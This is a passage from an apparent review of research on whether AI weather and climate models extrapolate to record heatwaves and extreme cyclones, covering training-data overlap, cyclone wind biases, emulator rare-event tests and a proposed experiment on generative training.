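A record can also be less new to a model if its training data extends past the years used to define the records. Zhang and colleagues defined records using data up to 2017, the same year the training data for Pangu-Weather and FuXi ended. But the GraphCast model they tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so its training data may have included events that broke some of the old records. This should have helped GraphCast, so it doesn't undermine their finding that it did badly.

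The problem is more serious for Wessel and colleagues because they report a success. They also take their records from 1979–2017, but they test on 2022, and WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021. Paris, one of their case studies, broke its 1979–2017 record on 19 July 2022, but it had been hotter within the model's training period, reaching 42.6 °C in July 2019.

Van Velthoven and colleagues close this gap by measuring records against 1979–2021. Their small GenCast was trained on data ending in 2018, yet it still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022 when ERA5 was used as the ground truth. So the AI models' success doesn't depend on having seen a higher temperature at the same place in the same month, though they may have seen similar heat elsewhere.

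A weather model also receives much of the answer as input, because two days before a heatwave peaks, the hot air is often already there or on its way. A forecast that tomorrow will be like today would catch some records on the later days of a heatwave. The climate emulators that cooled the land under warmer seas lacked this help because they had to produce the land's temperature themselves.

But a model can start from a good initial state and still forecast badly. When FourCastNet started from storms already stronger than any in its reduced training data, it predicted that they would weaken. A model also needs to have learned how such extreme states develop, and it can probably learn this from less extreme examples more easily for heatwaves than for cyclones. No one has yet tested this by removing the most extreme heatwaves from a model's training data.

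### Cyclone paths and cyclone winds

Cyclones are a harder test for generative models than heat. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the generative models GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) on 178 storms. Each forecast was an ensemble of about 50 members, scored by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position.

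Of the 41 storms in 2025 that could be scored, FGN gave more probability to the true position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in about 90%, and the operational GenCast did so in 78%. Both also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the ensemble. But at short and intermediate lead times, their peak winds were too weak compared with the operational analysis. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the analysis.

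The better path forecasts are weak evidence of extrapolation, because an extreme cyclone is unusual in its strength, not in the large-scale winds that mostly determine its path. The FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones predicted paths about as well as the version trained on all the data.

The training data are a likely cause of the weak winds. Cyclone winds in ERA5 are too weak, and the winds in both operational models stayed closer to ERA5's than to the operational analysis, even though the models were later trained on that analysis. A generative model that faithfully reproduces its training distribution also reproduces the errors in it. Averaging the ensemble didn't cause the weak winds, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the maximum in each member before calculating the mean.

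### Rare events in a very long simulation

The studies of record-breaking events include few truly extreme cases, and researchers disagree about what actually happened even in those. Sun and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by training an emulator on a short stretch of a climate simulation, having it generate a much longer one, and comparing the extremes with those from an equally long run of the original climate model.

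Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, using PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model that needs little computing power. They trained a deterministic emulator on 100 years of PlaSim data, then ran 50,000 summers with the emulator and 50,000 with PlaSim itself. They compared the return periods of week-long heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, meaning the average time between heatwaves of at least a given severity.

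The emulator got both the average and the variability of these temperatures wrong. Its return periods were off even for heatwaves that occur about once a decade. For France, its curve matched PlaSim's at a return period of around 2,000 years, but only because the two curves happened to cross there, so a check on the 2,000-year heatwave alone would have made the emulator look excellent.

This result is a clear warning against using such emulators to estimate the risk of very rare events. But the emulator was already failing inside its training range, since 100 years of training data contain about ten once-a-decade heatwaves, so the result doesn't test extrapolation alone. The emulator was also deterministic, so the result doesn't show how well a generative one would do.

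The emulator was still useful as a forecaster. Lancelin and colleagues ran 400 PlaSim simulations in parallel and used the emulator's forecasts to decide which to copy and which to stop, favouring those heading towards a heatwave. After correcting for this selection, they accurately estimated return periods of up to 50,000 years. For the rarest events, this took roughly a hundredth of the usual computation. The emulator only had to rank the simulations correctly, while the physics-based model produced the extremes themselves. This matches the evidence from recalibrated forecasts, in which AI models ranked days well but underestimated the peaks.

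### A test that would isolate generative training

The October studies show that AI ensembles can forecast record heat at least as well as ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022, but they give no good reason to credit generative training with extrapolation. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, and Van Velthoven and colleagues say theirs don't isolate a benefit from probabilistic training. Neither study compares a generative model with a deterministic one that has the same design and training data.

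The cyclone-removal experiment could supply that comparison. Researchers would train a deterministic and a generative version of one model, each with and without the strongest events. U-Cast would suit this well because its training is deterministic at first and then briefly probabilistic. Researchers would have to remove the strongest events from every region of the training data, or the model could learn about them from the regions where they remained.

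A long climate simulation would suit this comparison better than the real record. It would provide a single record of what happened, and training on a century and testing on thousands of years would yield many events beyond the training range. The deterministic model should receive a statistical correction fitted to ordinary weather, so that it also produces a distribution and can be evaluated with the same score as the generative model.

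As in the test proposed for rainfall, the important result would be how much accuracy each version loses when the strong events are missing from its training data. If the generative version lost clearly less, that would be direct evidence that learning the whole distribution helps a weather model extrapolate beyond its training data.
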